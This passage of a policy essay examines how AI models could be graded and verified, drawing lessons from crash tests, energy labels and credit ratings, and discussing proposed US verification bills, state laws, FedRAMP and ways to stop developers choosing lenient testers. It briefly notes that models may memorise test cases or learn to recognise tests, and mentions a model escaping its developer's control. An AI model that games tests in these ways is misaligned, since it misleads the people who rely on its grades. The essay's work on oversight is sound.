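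### Which lessons carry over to AI models?

A rater has to retest an AI model and grade each task separately, because a developer can change the model overnight and customers use it for thousands of tasks. By contrast, a car's crash performance changes little from month to month, and a light bulb has only one use. An overall star rating would be less informative for AI models than for cars, and even a car's overall rating can hide a high rollover risk.

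Physical tests are also easier to standardise. Two laboratories can agree on the speed and weight of a barrier, but two AI raters may get different results if they word the instructions differently. AI testing has the large advantage of not destroying the product. NHTSA usually learns from a single crash of each kind, whereas an AI rater can run 400 cases five times and measure how much the results vary.

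Whether a developer should know the test in advance depends on how it would use that knowledge. If Nissan fits better seat belts to pass a test, passengers are safer in real crashes too. But a model that memorises 400 benefits letters for a test is no better at writing the next one. An AI rater can therefore publish its procedures, as NHTSA does, but it should keep its test cases secret and vary them in ways developers don't expect, as IIHS did when it started crash-testing the passenger side of cars.

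The EU's ban on appliances that detect tests would be difficult to apply to AI, because a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas an engineer has to build test detection into a television. The rule on software updates is easier to apply. A developer that wanted to keep a grade could agree to announce every update, so that the rater knows when to retest.

AI models could crowd into the top grade much sooner than appliances did under energy labels. If an A requires an error rate below 1% and error rates halve every year, a model that starts at 8% would reach the limit for an A in three years. The rater should decide at the start what will trigger a new scale, as the EU did, and print the year of the scale beside the grade. But it should not make an A harder to get merely because many models earn one. A benefits office that accepts one wrong letter in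 200 doesn't need a grade that separates one in 400 from one in 800. Minimum standards should change only when the harm from an error changes, while a scale for comparing leading products can be reset often.

Car ratings are easier to check than AI ratings because the United States records every fatal road crash. Nobody keeps a similar record of wrong benefits letters. A rater could build one by asking a sample of offices to report the results of their monthly checks. Researchers could then apply Harless and Hoffer's method to AI by comparing the same office before and after it switched to a model with a different grade, so that differences between offices would not distort the result. If better grades did not lead to fewer wrong letters, the rater would have to change the test.

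Raters can measure most of an AI model's errors within days, while a bond may take years to fail, so they have less room to inflate an AI rating. Rare, severe errors are closer to the mortgage problem, because a test in normal conditions may contain none of them and many can occur at once. If a hundred benefits offices all buy the same A-rated model, a faulty update could harm all of them on the same day, whereas it would harm only one office if each used a different model. A good public grade makes such concentration more likely, so agencies that rely on a highly rated model need a second model or enough staff to take over.

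The credit agencies' history also supports paying for tests from public funds and letting the rater, rather than the developer, choose who runs them. Whether grades should carry legal weight is harder to decide. Grades without consequences may change little, although manufacturers redesigned cars to earn NHTSA's stars even though no minimum rating is required to sell a car. A rater could publish grades first and see whether buyers respond before lawmakers write the grades into rules, since removing them later can take years.

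## Could licensed private bodies do the testing instead?

A government could decide what a test of an AI model has to show and license private companies to do the testing. Supporters of these independent verification organizations expect them to hire faster than an agency and to invent new tests. But in most versions of the proposal the developer would choose its own verifier, as bond issuers chose their rating agencies before 2008, so the rules have to stop verifiers from being lenient with their customers.

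### How licensing would work

Suppose a government wants to know which letter-drafting tools get fewer than 3% of benefits letters wrong. With licensed verifiers, it would publish that limit and leave the measurement to others:

1. A company applies for a licence by explaining its test methods and showing that it is independent of AI developers.
2. A developer hires one of the licensed verifiers, or a neutral body assigns one.
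3. The verifier inspects records and tests the product with its own methods.
4. It reports the result, and any limits on what it could see, to the agency.
5. The agency reviews its work and withdraws the licence if the work is poor.

An ordinary accredited laboratory follows a published procedure, but these verifiers could choose their own. That freedom is easiest to defend when someone can check the outcome later. If a verifier reports an error rate of 2% and offices then find that 6% of letters are wrong, the agency knows the method was bad.

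### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a federal version of the proposal in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage, and the verifier would report every six months.

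The verifiers would assess only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. To count as catastrophic, the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pass even if it got half of all benefits letters wrong.

CAISI would license the verifiers and could order an extra audit to check a result. It would have to revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or had approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. The draft sets short deadlines for reporting problems:

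| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | It reports to CAISI | 7 days |
| The verifier sends that report | The developer tells CAISI how it will respond | 7 days |
| A verifier completes an audit | The developer sends CAISI a summary and its response | 30 days |
| A verifier decides that a developer's breach poses an imminent catastrophic risk | It refers the case to the Attorney General | 7 days |

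Buyers would see little of this. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CAISI would publish only summaries of findings across companies.

A bad report also probably could not stop a launch. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of these verifiers, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that an attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous product, but the draft's wording is narrower. It allows fines of up to $1 million a day and injunctions "ensuring compliance" with the verification rules. Those rules would require a developer to hire a verifier, open its records and file reports but, as Transformer points out, would not require it to follow the verifier's recommendations. The draft would also require large developers to comply with their own published safety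 frameworks, so a court might still stop a launch that violated one.

The standard leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% expects $10 billion of harm and approves the safeguards. A verifier who puts it at 20% expects $200 billion of harm and rejects them. Both could be honest, since *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to model such risks. Engineers can usually list the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model.

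The draft would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone could show by clear and convincing evidence that a verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few companies would take the job, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

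### The FRONTIER Act and the states

In June, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) that many observers expected the draft to fail because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. According to Transformer, the draft's clause overriding state laws on AI development was too broad for most Democrats.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the larger Act's verification rules, with changes, as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In October Kalkar and colleagues still listed the larger Act as a discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The FRONTIER Act, like the other pending AI bills, could lapse in early January.

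Anyone who revives the proposal will probably start from the newer text, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce, rather than CAISI, would license the verifiers. Verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Developers had no such procedure when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

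The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also corrects a perverse incentive in the draft, under which a verifier could lose its licence because a developer had ignored its warnings. The bill would let the verifier keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve.

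States have moved faster. Kalkar and colleagues list four that passed laws in 2026:

- **California** will officially recognise qualified verifiers, but no developer has to use one.
- **Connecticut** will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases.
- **Illinois** will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit for catastrophic risks from 2028.
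- **Virginia** has commissioned a study of whether verifiers would be useful.

Connecticut's pilot comes closest to rating AI by task, because its verifiers will assess systems in use. The FRONTIER Act would override state auditing rules for catastrophic risk, such as Illinois's, but would leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

### How far a finding reaches

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each of a verifier's findings to one defined use, and would limit verifiers' licences just as strictly. A verifier licensed to assess AI tutors in schools could not assess a company's cyber defences on the same licence. For AI tutors, they would want a verifier that has expertise in education as well as AI, and that gives teachers and parents findings they can use.

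The limit on findings prevents mistakes such as South advertising North's Grade B, which depends on reviewers that South doesn't have. But applying the limit literally would be expensive. On the assumptions used earlier for a ratings programme, a full test of one model on one task costs about $15,000 in marking, engineering and model use. Separate tests for 500 benefits offices would cost $7.5 million, mostly for repeating the same measurement. A verifier could instead test the drafts once for offices that use the same model, instructions and benefit rules, then test each office's reviewers separately.

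Restricted access can also limit what a verifier can conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and mostly supports conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

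These levels matter most for claims that outsiders can't test, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft, and much less for a letter-drafting tool.

### FedRAMP

The US government already uses private assessors to check cloud services before agencies buy them. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011, and GSA runs it. The traditional route has five steps:

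1. A company finds an agency that wants its service and will sponsor it.
2. The company documents how it meets a list of security controls. A service with a moderate potential for harm has to meet 323 of them.
3. It hires and pays an accredited assessor, who tests the controls and reports any weaknesses.
4. The agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP staff then review the file and list the service, so that other agencies can reuse the work.
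5. The company submits monthly security scans and pays for a new assessment each year.

The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, a private nonprofit, checks that assessors are competent. An assessor can also sell advice, but not to a company whose service it is assessing.

The process has been slow and expensive. GAO reported in January 2024 that agencies and companies estimated the cost at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Authorisation often took a year or more, and small companies struggled to find a sponsor.

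In March 2025 GSA announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and lets some services apply without a sponsor. GSA later said the average wait for its final review on the traditional route had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. In August 2025 it began prioritizing AI chat services.

Private assessors added testing capacity, but companies still had to wait for officials. The same could happen under the Great American AI Act, because CAISI, with a staff of roughly 30, would have to approve every verifier's methods and read its reports. The draft would help by authorising more money and letting CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

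FedRAMP's assessors also have an easier job in one respect, because the government gives them a detailed list of controls, while AI verifiers would have to work out what to check. A FedRAMP authorisation covers security, so an authorised chatbot may still write bad letters.

### Would competition produce the missing tests?

Hadfield tells people who would rather just fund CAISI that the tests do not exist yet. Researchers can attack a model and learn a lot, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. She argues that much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. If the law made developers hire verifiers, investors would have a reason to fund the science, and several companies could try different methods at once.

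Guaranteed customers would plausibly bring money and people into testing, but whether the money would produce better tests depends on what the customers want. A developer that has to buy verification will usually prefer a quick, cheap test that it can pass to one that finds more faults. Verifiers will compete on accuracy only if they lose something when their tests are inaccurate.

A private verifier that tests carelessly for catastrophic risks may face no consequences for years. If it approves five models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it has a 95% chance of getting through that year without one. A verifier that carelessly tests how models handle benefits letters would be found out much sooner, because offices can check a sample of letters every month. Competition between verifiers is therefore more likely to improve tests of ordinary work than tests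 of the dangers that the federal bills cover.

A testing company that invents a better test has a reason to keep it secret from competitors. If it does, buyers would have scores from different tests that they can't compare.

### How to stop developers from choosing lenient testers

Developers could shop around for a verifier, as bond issuers did for ratings. Honest verifiers with strict marking guides would then lose business until they relaxed their marking, even if nobody asked them to.

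Developers are already setting the terms of the emerging market for private testing. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic then chose the consultancy Accenture as a partner. This arrangement could give evaluators a much better view of the models, but it also makes their continued work depend on the companies they evaluate.

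Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would pick a qualified verifier under published rules. Verifiers would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more faults. They could not sell advice to the companies they assess. Drug companies similarly pay fees towards the US regulator's reviews of their products.

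They would also let verifiers report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. Sometimes the customer can't get the records either. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, they write, relied on an outside software developer for data and failed to give state auditors complete and timely information. A benefits office that uses an AI company's model could have the same problem, so they want the law to require developers to share what verifiers need.

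The fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but make its administrator a powerful buyer. A verifier that annoyed the administrator might get less work, and politicians who wanted to protect a company could pressure the administrator instead of the verifier. Assigning work by lot among qualified verifiers would reduce this risk, but it would do less about social ties, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff and contractors. Kalkar and colleagues accept that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones. Some of them work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a larger market.

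### Private testing with public checks

A government could combine the two approaches. A public body would write the marking guides and keep a secret set of reference cases, while private laboratories would do most of the tests and the public body would repeat some of them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents rated a mixture of verifiers and other checks at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. The survey measures only opinion, but its result fits the experience of financial auditing, where Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of public companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

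The reference cases would make grades from different laboratories comparable. The public body should keep the cases on its own computers or send them only to models it can test without exposing them, because a laboratory that held the cases could leak them to a customer.

The number of tests the public body has to repeat depends on how often laboratories cheat or make mistakes. Suppose a laboratory issues 40 grades a year and 8 are too generous. If the public body checks 5 at random, it has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the 8. If it checks 10, the chance rises to 92%. But if only 2 grades are too generous, checking 10 gives a 44% chance of picking at least one of them. The body should therefore also investigate complaints and suspiciously good results.

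A generous grade may still be correct. If a laboratory finds 12 errors in 400 letters and the public body finds 20 in a different 400, chance could easily explain the gap. Marking the laboratory's original 400 letters again is a better check. If the public body finds 20 errors where the laboratory found 12, its experts can examine the 8 disputed letters to see who was right. Some full reruns would still be necessary, because marking the letters again won't reveal whether the laboratory gave the model unusually good instructions or extra computing.

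The public body could also disguise letters with known errors as an ordinary job and send them to a laboratory. Forensic laboratories use tests like this to find out how carefully their staff normally work.

The government would still need its own experts. For the programme costed earlier, which tests 20 models on 10 tasks, the table compares a public body that does all the work with one that repeats a tenth of it and employs six inspectors to license and visit laboratories.

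| Full-time jobs in the public body | Does all the testing | Repeats a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 33 | 8 |
| Engineers | 10 | 5 |
| Statisticians | 4 | 4 |
| Security staff | 5 | 5 |
| Workplace specialists | 10 | 10 |
| Managers, lawyers and editors | 10 | 10 |
| Laboratory inspectors | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **72** | **48** |
| **Yearly cost** | **About $20 million** | **About $14.5 million** |

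The public body would need a third fewer staff, mostly people who mark answers. It would still need experts to write new cases each year, engineers to maintain the tests and specialists who know each workplace. The private laboratories would spend at least another $8 million on their share of the work, before overheads and profit, so splitting the work would cost more in total.

Licensing private laboratories becomes more attractive as the number of products grows. Many companies build letter-drafting or applicant-screening tools on the same few models, and buyers need grades for those tools. With 200 products instead of 20, a public body that did all the testing would need about 370 people, while one that repeated a tenth of the licensed laboratories' tests would need about 80. A government could therefore start by testing a few models itself and license laboratories later, when its reference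 tests are good enough to check their work.
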